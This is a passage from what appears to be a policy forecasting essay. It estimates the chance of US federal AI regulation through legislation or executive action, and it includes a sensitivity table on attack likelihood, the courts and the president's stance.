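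Each route's chance of success is the product of the chances of its two steps. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that both fail. Without an attack, that chance is 1 − (0.91 × 0.90), or about 18%.

If the chance of an attack is 20%, the total is (0.20 × 67%) + (0.80 × 18%), or about 28%. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, but that event had to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a smaller attack might move Congress.

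| Input that changes | Low case | High case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 5% | 50% | 21% to 43% |
| Chance of an attack, at the extremes | 0% | 100% | 18% to 67% |
| Courts | Strike down every claim | Uphold every claim | 17% to 41% |
| President | Refuses both routes | Supports both routes | 0% to 64% |

Raising the chance of an attack from 5% to 50% doubles the total probability. But the president's attitude affects the total more than the chance of an attack does, even if that chance goes from zero to 100%. An attack would matter largely because it might change his mind. If he vetoes every bill and forbids officials to claim the power themselves, the total is zero unless Congress overrides him, because both routes need his consent. If he signs whatever Congress passes and has officials claim the power in any case, the total is 64%, though that figure depends on the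 invented numbers.

The calculation treats the two routes as independent, but they tend to succeed or fail together, because a president who would sign a bill is also more likely to let officials act without one. The total on these inputs is therefore probably somewhat below 28%. Trump's term runs past the end of 2028, so the estimate depends heavily on his view of regulation.
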